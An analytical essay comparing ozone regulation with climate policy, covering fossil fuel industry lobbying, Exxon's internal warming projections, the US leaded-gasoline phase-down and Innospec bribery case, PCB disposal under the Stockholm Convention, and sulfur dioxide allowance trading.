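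Obama had no such control over American emissions. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. He made his 2014 promise to China without a new law and relied largely on regulations, including one for power stations. The Supreme Court suspended that rule in February 2016, before it took effect, and the Trump administration later repealed it. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy, and in 2025 a different Congress cut many of them back. States, companies or voters who had taken no part in the talks with China could reverse what the president had promised.

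China's leaders face no comparable vote, but they do not control every source of emissions either. Victor notes that countries like China and India have tight administrative control over some industries, while others operate largely without it. China's government had the same problem on a much smaller scale with illegal CFC-11 production.

A country in climate talks is therefore quite different from a CFC producer like DuPont. Its delegate represents power companies, car owners and farmers who have not agreed to anything, so counting countries understates the number of greenhouse gas sources.

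## Fossil fuel companies as organised opponents of climate policy

A climate negotiator's promises can fail at home because millions of drivers and farmers never agreed to them, but some of the people with the most to lose from climate policy run a few very large companies. Thirty-two fuel and cement producers account for about half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. Having so few producers has not made these emissions easy to regulate. Many of the companies organised against regulation, starting less than two years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

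### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, congressional testimony, press reports and interviews. The Montreal Protocol had just imposed mandatory cuts on chemical companies, and the coalition's founders wanted to keep governments from imposing similar cuts on carbon dioxide emissions.

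The coalition began with 16 member organisations and had 79 by June 1991. Electric utilities made up about 22 per cent of the membership on average, and coal, steel and railway companies another 22 per cent. Oil and gas companies accounted for only 15 per cent, although the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, represented all the large oil companies from the start.

Membership was cheap, with dues in 1994 ranging from $2,500 to $10,000. The coalition spent $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001. In Olson's theory, each company leaves the cost to others, but with dues this low, a company had little to gain by doing so. A utility that expected a climate rule to cost it $10 million would break even on dues of $10,000 if paying them raised the chance of defeating the rule by 0.1 percentage points.

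The coalition's spokesmen told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would cost too much, and that the United States should not act before developing countries did. According to a report they commissioned in 1989, a 20 per cent cut in carbon emissions by 2000 would raise electricity costs by 20 per cent for industry and 15 per cent for households. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's later studies, has since said that he and his colleagues deliberately avoided fully accounting for the cost of inaction.

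At the 1992 Rio conference, the coalition insisted that developing countries cut their emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle thinks it chose this demand because developing countries were sure to refuse. The talks produced a climate convention without binding limits, and the coalition then urged the Senate to approve it.

In December 1995, the United Nations climate panel found a "discernible human influence on global climate", which made it harder to argue that the science was uncertain. That same month, the coalition's scientists told it in a draft paper that nearly all the sceptics' scientific arguments were wrong. The coalition still joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the panel's key chapter. The attack failed to sway other governments, and BP left the coalition in October 1996.

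The coalition's lobbyists had more success with arguments about cost and fairness. They met members of Congress every week and helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. That autumn the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". A November memo in the online archive ClimateFiles deals with coordinating spokespeople for an "astroturf" campaign, meaning one that passes off paid lobbying as a grassroots movement.

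The Clinton administration accepted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June, officials wrote that Bush had acted "in part, based on input from you". Officials often flatter their guests, so this is weak evidence of influence. The coalition alone probably does not explain the Senate's unanimous vote either, since many of the 95 senators came from states with little coal or oil. But it did help set the conditions they voted on, which the Kyoto negotiators were unlikely to meet.

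Most of the large oil and car companies followed BP out of the coalition over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and the environmental group Ozone Action. A photograph published by Grist shows protesters in devil costumes confronting Shell over its membership at its annual meeting in May 1997. In March 2000 the coalition reorganised to admit only trade associations. It stopped operating in the summer of 2001 and announced its end the following January.

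Embarrassment was only part of the reason companies left the coalition. When it tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most members saw no need to pay because they thought the Senate had already blocked the treaty. A company that left could also keep opposing climate rules through its trade association, without its name on the coalition's membership list.

### Lobbying when a law might pass

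An earlier study, *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018), estimated how much companies and other groups spent on climate lobbying. Brulle searched American lobbying disclosures for terms such as "greenhouse", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 reports that mentioned them. He assumed that each sector's spending on climate was proportional to the share of its reports that mentioned climate, so if 9 per cent of its reports did so in a given year, he counted 9 per cent of its lobbying budget as climate lobbying.

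By this method, all sides together spent more than $2 billion on lobbying from 2000 to 2016, in 2016 dollars. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Spending peaked in 2009 at $362 million. Metcalf and Weisbach had expected a carbon tax to raise around $100 billion a year, so lobbying in the peak year cost about a third of one per cent of the annual amount at stake.

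| Congress | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying, $ million | House and Senate majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | 100 | 92.5 | Republican |
| 2007–2008 | 124 | 442.8 | Democratic |
| 2009–2010 | 248 | 715.5 | Democratic |
| 2011–2012 | 114 | 315.3 | Split |
| 2013–2014 | 234 | 228.9 | Split |
| 2015–2016 | 92 | 153.8 | Republican |

Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–2014 as in 2009–2010, but companies and other groups spent less than a third as much on lobbying. Few of the later bills could become law under a divided government, and about half of them aimed to hinder climate action. Companies seem to have spent more when a law that could hurt or help them was more likely to pass, as Olson and Stigler would both expect.

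The sectors that produce or use fossil fuels, together with general business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Brulle did not record which side anyone took, so his data cannot show how much of this money opposed climate policy. In Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, he attributes the 2009 peak in spending to companies working to upend the climate bill then before Congress, but some utilities lobbied for the bill, and the House passed it that year. A study of 98 policy issues that Brulle cites found that the side with more money had no consistent advantage. It also found a strong bias towards leaving existing policy alone, which helped opponents of climate laws more than supporters.

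### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon's records are evidence against the idea that oil companies resisted climate policy because they sincerely doubted the science. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 published papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperature. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

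The researchers compared each projection with actual temperatures up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched the observed warming per decade, within the margins of error, and 12 matched once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels. Because some documents contained high and low scenarios, the researchers also counted each graph or table once, which gave ten matches out of 12 on the first test and nine on the second. The published range of 63 to 83 per cent covers all these results.

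On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C a decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The projections also had high "skill scores", which measure how much a forecast improves on assuming no change. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade, a forecast of 0.15°C has a quarter of the error of a forecast of zero, so it scores about 75 per cent. Exxon's own models averaged between 72 and 75 per cent.

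In public, however, the company's chief executives questioned climate predictions. Lee Raymond wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, and his successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models "simply are not that good".

Sixteen projections are a small sample, and a projection with wide error bars passes the matching tests more easily. Five of the 12 documents had appeared in scientific publications, so Exxon had not kept all of this secret. Supran and colleagues disclose that they received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund and that two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies. These connections are a good reason to check the calculations, which anyone can do with public temperature records. A company spokesman replied in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, a news story about the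 study, that ExxonMobil's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. His reply is consistent with the results, but it does not explain the executives' statements.

DuPont's managers accepted limits on CFCs in 1986 after their own scientists warned them. Exxon had received advice of similar quality several years earlier but resisted climate policy, so what the two companies knew cannot explain why they responded differently.

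### Assets that a rule would make worthless

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) divides assets into those that cause climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and those that climate change threatens, such as beach houses and fisheries. Climate policy lowers the value of the first kind and protects the second, while warming does the reverse. Owners therefore fight over policy, and the more their assets are worth, the more political power they tend to have.

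How hard an owner fights climate policy also depends on how easily it can get out of its investment. An investment fund can sell its oil shares quickly. An oil company has its money in reserves, drilling equipment and refineries that are of little use for anything else, and if it sells a field, the buyer then has the same reason to oppose climate policy. Colgan and colleagues call the conflict "existential" when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. They cite an estimate that keeping warming below 2°C could wipe out the value of $4 trillion of the fossil fuel industry's investments.

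Under this theory, the balance of power can change. Each policy that closes coal mines should leave fewer mine owners to fight the next one, while floods and fires give more property owners a reason to demand action. In 2017, investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 in support of the Paris Agreement. But writing a letter takes a large investor little effort, and the same funds often own oil shares. Green (2025), in *Existential Politics*, still considers the owners of low-carbon businesses few and politically weak, and proposes using tax, finance and trade rules to create more of them.

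American coal does not fit the theory well. Production has fallen by more than half since 2008, yet the federal government was friendlier to coal in 2025 than in 2010. Colgan and colleagues sensibly allow for culture and institutions as well as economic interests, but this makes their theory harder to test, because almost any exception could be attributed to culture or institutions.

### DuPont and the oil companies compared

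Each company's position depended largely on how much of its revenue a rule threatened, whether it could make the substitute, and what it expected to earn afterwards.

| | Revenue at risk | Ability to make the substitute | Expected profit under regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and CFCs, 1986 | About 2% | Strong: promising compounds and a large research budget | Higher, with few competitors |
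| A typical oil company | Most of it | Partial: it can build wind farms, but so can many others | Lower |
| A typical coal miner | Nearly all of it | None | Little or none |
| A utility with mostly gas plants | Some | Strong: it already owns cleaner plants than its rivals | Possibly higher |

Suppose a chemical company and an oil company each make $50 million a year in profit. The chemical company makes $1 million of that from CFCs. If a ban lets it make $3 million from substitutes instead, its profit rises by $2 million. The oil company makes $45 million from oil. If climate policy ended that business and the company made $5 million from wind power instead, its profit would fall by $40 million. Both companies could afford a lobbyist, but the chemical company would lobby for regulation and the oil company against it.

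Few companies could make DuPont's replacement for CFC-12, but the replacement for petrol is often electricity, which oil companies have no particular advantage in producing.

DuPont's record is probably the best evidence that interests matter more than a company's character. In July 1989, sixteen months after DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, one of its employees testified to Congress on behalf of the Global Climate Coalition. According to Brulle, the employee called the evidence of harm inconclusive and opposed action by the United States alone, much as DuPont had done over CFCs in the 1970s. DuPont had owned the oil company Conoco since 1981, and oil brought in far more of its revenue than CFCs did.

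DuPont, which had sold the oil company Conoco in the late 1990s, helped found the US Climate Action Partnership in 2007. This group of companies and environmental organisations asked Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Oil companies also joined, which complicates the comparison between DuPont and the fossil fuel industry. BP's American company was a founder, and ConocoPhillips joined soon afterwards. Brulle describes research by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, who argues that companies like these preferred no law at all but wanted to influence one in case it passed. Some also belonged to a coal lobby that opposed the climate bill. BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership in February 2010, when the bill was in trouble in the Senate.

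### Rivals, suppliers and workers

A company can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more, as Amanda Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). Suppose a carbon price of $20 a tonne applies to a coal plant that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour and a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes. The coal plant's costs rise by $20 per megawatt-hour and the gas plant's by $8. If the coal plant sets the market price of electricity and passes on its full cost increase, the gas plant gains $12 on every megawatt-hour. In 2009 and 2010, utilities with many gas plants did lobby for the climate bill, while those with many coal plants lobbied against it.

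Divisions like this give a government potential allies inside an industry, but coal producers also have allies outside theirs. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, argue that opposition also comes from companies that buy from or sell to carbon-intensive industries. Railways belonged to the Global Climate Coalition partly because they carried coal. Refrigerator makers similarly joined the CFC producers' lobby, but they could switch to a new coolant and keep their business. Railways would lose coal freight if solar power replaced coal, because solar power needs no fuel deliveries.

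Workers strengthen the opposition too. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Matto Mildenberger compares Norway, Australia and the United States and describes a "double representation" of carbon polluters. Mine owners and industrialists have influence in parties of the right, while unions in the same industries have influence in parties of the left, so voters can change the government without removing either group's influence. The resolution against Kyoto fits this pattern. Hagel was a Republican, Byrd was a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and the miners' union opposed the treaty.

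CFC producers had no comparable workforce. About 2,300 people made CFCs in the whole European Community in the late 1970s. Colgan and colleagues report that in the Polish town of Bełchatów, a single company employs 8,000 people in a coal mine and its power stations, and most of the other residents depend on it indirectly. A politician who wants to represent Bełchatów can hardly ignore these people, even if the company never hires a lobbyist.

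### Voters and free riders

Some critics think this overstates the role of companies. Lieberman (1998), in *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, a paper opposing the Kyoto Protocol, agrees that CFC producers backed their phase-out for profit. He thinks the more important difference is that the Montreal Protocol covered one class of chemicals, while carbon dioxide comes from all use of fossil fuels. On this view, climate policy struggles because it costs ordinary people much more, and a government would face resistance even if no oil company opposed it.

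Washington State provides a rough test of oil companies' influence, because its residents have voted directly on carbon pricing. In 2016 about 59 per cent rejected a carbon tax, although oil companies spent little on the campaign. In 2018 the companies spent roughly $30 million fighting a carbon fee, and about 57 per cent voted against it. The proposals were different, and some environmental groups had opposed the first one, but the results do not clearly show that the money had a large effect. In 2024 about 62 per cent voted to keep a system of tradeable emission permits that the state legislature had passed three years earlier with BP's support, perhaps because people who reject a new charge may still prefer to keep an existing one.

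In 2025 Canada's government dropped the carbon charge that households paid on fuel but kept a separate one for large industrial emitters. If concentrated interests always won, the industrial charge would have been dropped first. It survived partly because industrial emitters pay only for emissions above a set benchmark, so their average cost is low. Drivers saw the full household charge at every fill-up, and many did not notice the rebate or did not believe in it.

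Voters' reluctance therefore matters a good deal, but partly because companies can appeal to it. The 1997 advertising campaign warned about petrol prices because people already disliked paying them. Opponents of CFC limits had no comparable cost to warn about.

Free riding between countries, the other common explanation, does not easily explain why Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine the scientific case for holding warming to 1.5°C. A country that only wanted a free ride should be pleased when others cut their emissions. Colgan and colleagues interpret Saudi Arabia's efforts as an attempt to stop anyone from acting, because lower demand anywhere reduces the value of its oil.

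This explanation is persuasive for oil exporters, but less so for countries that import most of their fuel and have still made only modest cuts. For those countries, free riding remains a reasonable explanation. The two explanations also work together. Fear of foreign competitors led DuPont to ask for a treaty, while the Global Climate Coalition used the same fear to oppose one. A company's expected profits seem to determine whether this fear leads it to support or oppose a treaty.

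### Company positions since 2017

Exxon endorsed a carbon tax in 2017, which Colgan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to avoid stricter rules. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed an Exxon lobbyist saying that such a tax would never happen and was useful mainly as a talking point. The company apologised and said his comments did not represent its position.

In 2020 BP went further than most of its rivals by promising to cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 per cent in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it raised planned oil and gas spending to about $10 billion a year and cut its low-carbon investment plans by more than $5 billion a year. Its shares had lagged behind those of competitors that stayed with oil. BP had the skills and money to build wind farms, but its investors did not expect them to earn as much as oil and gas.

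A 2025 American law cut subsidies for wind and solar power but kept the tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide, which oil companies are well placed to earn. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

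Oil companies did not want every climate rule repealed. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, urged Trump in November 2024 to stay in the Paris Agreement. The American Petroleum Institute supported repealing the endangerment finding for vehicles, which burn its members' products, but not for fixed sites such as power stations and oil facilities. One likely reason is that federal authority over those sites helps companies defend themselves against lawsuits and separate state rules.

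## Leaded gasoline, PCBs and sulfur dioxide

CFCs came from fewer companies than greenhouse gases do and were also cheaper to replace, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered more. Three other pollutants combine these two factors differently. A handful of companies made the lead compounds in gasoline, yet some drivers were still burning leaded fuel in 2021. One company made more than half of the world's PCBs, chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment. It stopped in 1977, but most of the material contaminated with PCBs still exists. Sulfur dioxide came from hundreds of American power plants, whose emissions fell by about two-thirds in twenty years.

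### Lead in American gasoline

Refiners started adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, a measure of how well fuel resists igniting too early in the engine. In 1924 five workers died after convulsions at a Standard Oil refinery, but almost all gasoline still contained lead until the 1970s. By then researchers were finding that lead from exhaust could lower children's intelligence, and they later linked it to high blood pressure in adults.

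Four American companies made the lead additive for gasoline in the 1970s: Ethyl, DuPont, PPG and Nalco. They sold it to roughly 300 refineries, which supplied about 100 million cars. The EPA could not inspect the cars' exhaust, and it chose to regulate the refineries instead of the four additive makers.

Lead ruins catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust, and the EPA's first rule on leaded gasoline aimed to protect them. From July 1974, all but the smallest filling stations had to sell unleaded gasoline, and new cars with converters had to have fuel inlets that accepted only an unleaded nozzle. Demand for leaded gasoline then fell as old cars were scrapped.

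From October 1979 the EPA also limited how much lead refineries used. The limit for large refiners, which soon became 0.5 grams per gallon, was an average over all their gasoline, including unleaded (Newell and Rogers 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). A refinery making 100 million gallons could therefore use 50 million grams of lead, whether it added the lead to 50 million gallons or to 25 million gallons at twice the concentration. The smallest refineries could use more than five times as much lead per gallon.

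Lead additive makers resisted the phase-down throughout. Ethyl sued over the EPA's original limits and lost in 1976. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, the industry tried to reverse the phase-down three more times, in 1978, 1982 and 1985.

The makers' best chance to weaken the limits came in August 1981, when the Reagan White House began reviewing them. The makers argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway, and small refiners asked for relief. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the limits instead. Many refiners who had opposed lead rules since the 1920s had turned against the White House's plan to weaken them, a reversal that Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, calls the most surprising part of the episode. According to Newell and Rogers, this happened because several large refiners had already bought equipment that let them use less lead than the law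 allowed, so they wanted to keep the rules and end the exemptions for their smaller rivals. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control about the dangers of lead also made it harder for the administration to weaken the limits.

The makers of lead additives were few enough to organise and had a lot to lose, but refineries no longer needed them as much. Isomerisation, a refinery process that rearranges fuel molecules, replaced about 40 per cent of the octane lost in the final phase-down. Other additives supplied about a third, and other refinery processes most of the rest. DuPont could sell a new coolant to a customer that gave up CFC-12, but a lead additive maker had much less to offer a refinery that could make high-octane fuel with its own equipment. It therefore had little reason to support a rule as DuPont had.

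### Trading lead credits

The 1982 rules limited lead to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline and no longer counted unleaded gasoline toward a refinery's lead allowance. A refinery whose leaded output fell by half now lost half of its allowance.

Refineries could also meet the limit jointly. Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline, so each may use 11 million grams of lead. One has modern equipment and uses 8 million grams. The other needs 14 million and buys the first refinery's spare 3 million. Together they use 22 million grams in 20 million gallons, an average of 1.1 grams per gallon. Before 1985 credits typically cost less than a cent a gram, so the second refinery would have paid under $30,000.

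Small refiners doubted they could rely on such a market. In January 1983 a court struck down an interim lead limit for them, partly because it found little evidence that an untested credit market would develop in time, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). Trading did start slowly, with refiners trading rights equal to about 7 per cent of the lead they used in the third quarter of 1983, but by the second quarter of 1987 the figure was over 50 per cent.

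The EPA estimated that a much lower limit, 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, would add $608 million to refining costs in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Three-quarters of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, the newest part of the research, but even without them the benefits were about three times the cost. The EPA thought the real difference in cost between leaded and unleaded gasoline was less than two cents a gallon, far below the 25 cents that a carbon tax of $25 a tonne would add.

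The limit on lead fell to 0.5 grams per gallon in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. To ease the change, the EPA let refiners save credits for staying under the limit. A refinery that made 10 million gallons at 0.3 grams in late 1985 was 2 million grams under its limit. In 1986 it could add those 2 million grams to its new allowance of 1 million and make another 10 million gallons at 0.3 grams. Refiners saved 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had predicted, and could use them until the end of 1987. Newell and Rogers estimate that saving credits cut the industry's costs by more than $225 million.

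The small number of lead additive makers helped the EPA enforce its rules, because it could compare the lead that refineries reported using with the amount their suppliers reported selling. The agency had no equally good check on reported gasoline volumes, and it brought more cases over false gasoline figures than over false lead figures.

The rules also attracted hundreds of new participants. Large filling stations could earn credits by mixing alcohol into leaded gasoline. A station that bought 10,000 gallons containing 1.1 grams of lead each and added 1,000 gallons of alcohol now had 11,000 gallons, which entitled it to 12,100 grams of lead. Its fuel contained only 11,000 grams, so it could sell credits for the other 1,100, worth between $22 and $55 at early 1985 prices of two to five cents a gram. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985 and about 600 a year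 later, compared with some 250 ordinary refineries. Their reports contained many mistakes, and a false credit could be sold several times before the EPA noticed it.

The EPA had expected most violations to come from a few large refiners, but small ones committed most of them. Through 1986, the agency issued 71 notices of violation and proposed $17.8 million in penalties. In 1987, after it began auditing suspect companies, it issued only 17 notices but proposed more than $54 million in penalties. The agency ended up supervising far more businesses than an official count of refineries would have indicated.

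Between 1979 and 1988 the refinery limits accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in gasoline lead, or more than half a million tons. Most of the fall came from drivers gradually replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel because of the catalytic converter rule. Congress and the EPA did not completely ban lead in road fuel until 1996, 22 years after that rule, partly because the EPA believed that older engines needed a little lead to run properly.

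### The last additive maker

The United States, China and India had already stopped using leaded gasoline when UNEP began a campaign against it in 2002. Most of the former Soviet republics and the Middle East had stopped by 2003, most of Africa by 2006 and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

As these markets closed, fewer companies sold the additive, tetraethyl lead. By 2010, American court documents described Innospec as the world's only manufacturer. Its British subsidiary, formerly called Associated Octel, had a plant at Ellesmere Port in north-west England. Britain banned leaded gasoline in 2000, but the company could still sell the additive abroad, and no treaty limited its production.

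Innospec kept some of those sales through bribery. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* (2010) describes at least $4 million in kickbacks, paid or promised, for five Iraqi contracts between 2000 and 2003. The company inflated the contract prices by about 10 per cent to cover them. It then paid or promised another $1.5 million to Iraqi oil officials, and in 2006 spent $150,000 to ensure Iraq did not approve a competing product. In Indonesia it paid about $2.9 million in bribes.

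The payments were small compared with the business they protected. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of foreign bribery cases, the contracts brought in $177 million in revenue and $60 million in profit. The company therefore made 34 cents of profit on every dollar of sales of a product that most of the world had banned. It accepted in a British court that its bribes had prolonged the use of tetraethyl lead, the Chester Chronicle reported.

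A sole producer has an unusually strong reason to bribe governments to keep leaded gasoline. If four companies had still been making the additive, one that paid a bribe might have lost the contract to a competitor. Innospec could expect to make every sale that its bribes preserved, so its share of the gain, in Olson's terms, was 100 per cent.

Having one producer also made it easy to know whom to prosecute. Innospec pleaded guilty in March 2010 and agreed to a settlement of $40.2 million with British and American authorities, about two-thirds of its profit on the corrupt contracts. Part of that sum covered unrelated sales to Cuba. The Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* records that four executives were later convicted in Britain. Dennis Kerrison received the longest prison sentence, four years, which the Court of Appeal reduced to three. Two others went to prison and one received a suspended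 sentence. In Indonesia, a former director of the state oil company got five years for taking $190,000 from Innospec's agent. These punishments were for bribery, and selling the additive remained legal wherever the buyer's government allowed it.

North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2016, and Algeria was the last country to stop. Its energy ministry announced the decision in June 2021, and filling stations ran out of leaded fuel in July. The national oil company, Sonatrach, sold the fuel, so the government could have ended sales without supervising drivers.

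UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) credits the end of leaded gasoline with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion a year. These figures must describe the worldwide phase-out since the 1970s, because Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, has fewer than 50 million people. Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel, and much of the lead from car exhaust remains in roadside soil.

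### PCBs after Monsanto stopped

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily chlorine compounds that resist fire. Manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with them to prevent explosions, and also mixed them into paint, building sealants and carbonless copy paper. PCBs build up in the food chain, and exposure before birth can impair a child's learning. According to *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022), companies in at least ten countries made more than 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs between 1930 and 1993. The American company Monsanto made over half of that total. Soon after large-scale production began in the 1930s, it recognised that PCBs were toxic.

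Monsanto was almost the only American producer of PCBs, so its decision to stop in 1977 ended nearly all of the country's output. Congress had voted in 1976 to ban their manufacture, and the EPA's ban followed in 1979. Monsanto therefore gave up only a year or two of legal production, so its exit is weak evidence that concentrated producers give in easily. Concentration did make the ban easier to apply, since one company's plants accounted for almost all the production it covered.

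A factory in Czechoslovakia made PCBs until 1984 and exported almost half of its output to other Eastern Bloc countries. Companies in other countries kept making them into the early 1990s, and Melymuk and colleagues report that North Korea still does.

The quantity of PCB waste can grow after production ends, whereas a CFC bank can only shrink. International rules cover material that contains more than 50 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram, so one kilogram of pure PCBs can turn almost 20 tonnes of clean oil into regulated waste. Repair workers spread PCBs this way when they topped up old transformers with ordinary oil or used the same pump on several transformers. The original 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs became about 17 million tonnes of contaminated material, of which more than 10 million tonnes remain.

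Some owners dilute PCBs on purpose. In the Dominican Republic, transformer shops repeatedly replaced the oil with clean oil until the concentration fell below the limit, then sold the drained oil to illegal foundries. Owners in Malawi poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it.

About half of all PCBs went into transformers, and electricity companies own many of those transformers, so officials can find much of the stock by asking relatively few owners. One Czech electricity company held more than 14,000 contaminated items. In Toronto, 455 sites held about 424 tonnes of pure PCBs in 2006. Canada passed a law in 2008 setting deadlines for owners to stop using PCBs, and by 2016 Toronto had seven sites with less than a tonne.

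The United States has no such deadline. Its transformer register relies on owners to report their own equipment. It listed 20,130 transformers between 1998 and 2018, but owners disposed of more than 180,000 in the same period. Melymuk and colleagues estimate that the amount of pure PCBs in registered transformers fell by only 3 per cent in about 15 years. Even that fall is doubtful, because their totals rise from 770 tonnes in 2006 to 776 in 2020. The United States had the most concentrated production, yet it has done worse at finding the PCBs it sold than two countries that used far less.

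PCBs in buildings are harder to find. A school's owner may not know that the sealant around its windows contains them, and most national inventories leave such materials out. Germany estimated that about 12,000 tonnes of PCBs remained in its sealants, paints and similar products in 2013, releasing 7 to 12 tonnes a year. At most 0.1 per cent escapes each year, compared with 3.66 per cent of the CFC-11 in insulating foam, so these buildings could keep releasing PCBs for as long as they stand.

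### The 2025 and 2028 deadlines

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, took effect in 2004 and bans PCB production. According to *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs* (Harte, 2025), a presentation from the treaty's secretariat, governments must also make "determined efforts" to find PCB equipment and remove it from use by 2025, and to have its contents and other contaminated equipment safely managed by 2028. This wording is hard to enforce because a government that tries hard but misses the deadlines has arguably still complied, and it is difficult to prove a violation if a government has not counted its transformers.

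Progress has been far too slow to meet the 2028 deadline. By 2016 governments had eliminated only 17 per cent of the contaminated material, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. Meeting the deadline would have required around a million tonnes a year. At the old rate, eliminating 10 million tonnes would take another fifty years.

Melymuk and colleagues found that 23 countries had achieved safe management and 34 were making progress towards it, so at most 30 per cent were on track. The study relied mostly on governments' own reports, some dating from 2004, and fewer than 60 governments had answered the treaty's latest questionnaire. Some countries may have done more than they reported, while others had counted only the transformers owned by the state electricity company. In December 2025, two weeks before the first deadline, Harte's presentation listed the treaty's next progress report as still under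 development.

Cost is a large part of the problem. International projects have spent or committed about $450 million to eliminate 88,000 tonnes of waste, or roughly $5,000 a tonne. At that rate, eliminating 10 million tonnes would cost $50 billion. Larger projects would probably cost less per tonne, because the average includes training and other preparation. Even so, few of the countries that still hold most of the waste could pay even a fraction of that total. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances work under the treaty, is funding an elimination programme in Cameroon, Eswatini, Gabon, Madagascar, Nigeria and Uganda.

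PCB producers have paid only through legal settlements. Governments could have charged them a disposal fee on every kilogram they sold, and the fee would have been easy to collect because there were few producers. This was no longer possible once the chemicals were in equipment in at least 114 countries.

### A meter in every chimney

Coal contains sulfur, so power stations that burn it release sulfur dioxide. The gas turns into acid in the air and falls as acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. Because sulfur dioxide is a by-product of burning coal, regulators had no single manufacturer whose production they could stop, as they had with Monsanto and PCBs.

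In the 1970s, American rules limited the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the air around a plant. Electricity companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). The local air improved, but the gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 limited total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 of the dirtiest coal-fired generating units, at about 110 plants. Other units could join early, which brought the number to 445 in 1995. The second phase, from 2000, covered about 3,200 units and set a national limit of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

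Each plant had to install monitors that continuously measured the flow of gas through the chimney and the concentration of sulfur dioxide in it. Multiplying the two gives the emissions. For example, a chimney releasing 2 million cubic metres of gas an hour, with 2 grams of sulfur dioxide in each cubic metre, emits 4 tonnes of sulfur dioxide an hour. Earlier American schemes for trading pollution rights had lacked monitoring that officials could enforce, as Gorman and Solomon (2002) point out, and most attracted less participation.

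The government gave plants a fixed number of allowances, each good for one ton of sulfur dioxide, mostly in proportion to the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Plants could trade allowances or save them for later, as refineries had done with lead credits. The law fined companies $2,000 for every ton they emitted without an allowance, around ten times the late-1990s price of an allowance or more. The EPA compared the meter reading with the company's allowance account and charged for the difference, without having to prove that a particular ton had harmed anyone.

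Compliance with the sulfur dioxide scheme was nearly 100 per cent. Companies received a fixed number of allowances, so they could not create more by overstating their output, as they could under the lead-credit scheme. Officials could also identify every participant in advance because large power stations are easy to locate.

Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, while electricity generation from coal rose 25 per cent. Emissions per unit of coal power therefore fell by almost half. Total emissions reached the long-term limit in 2007 and had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

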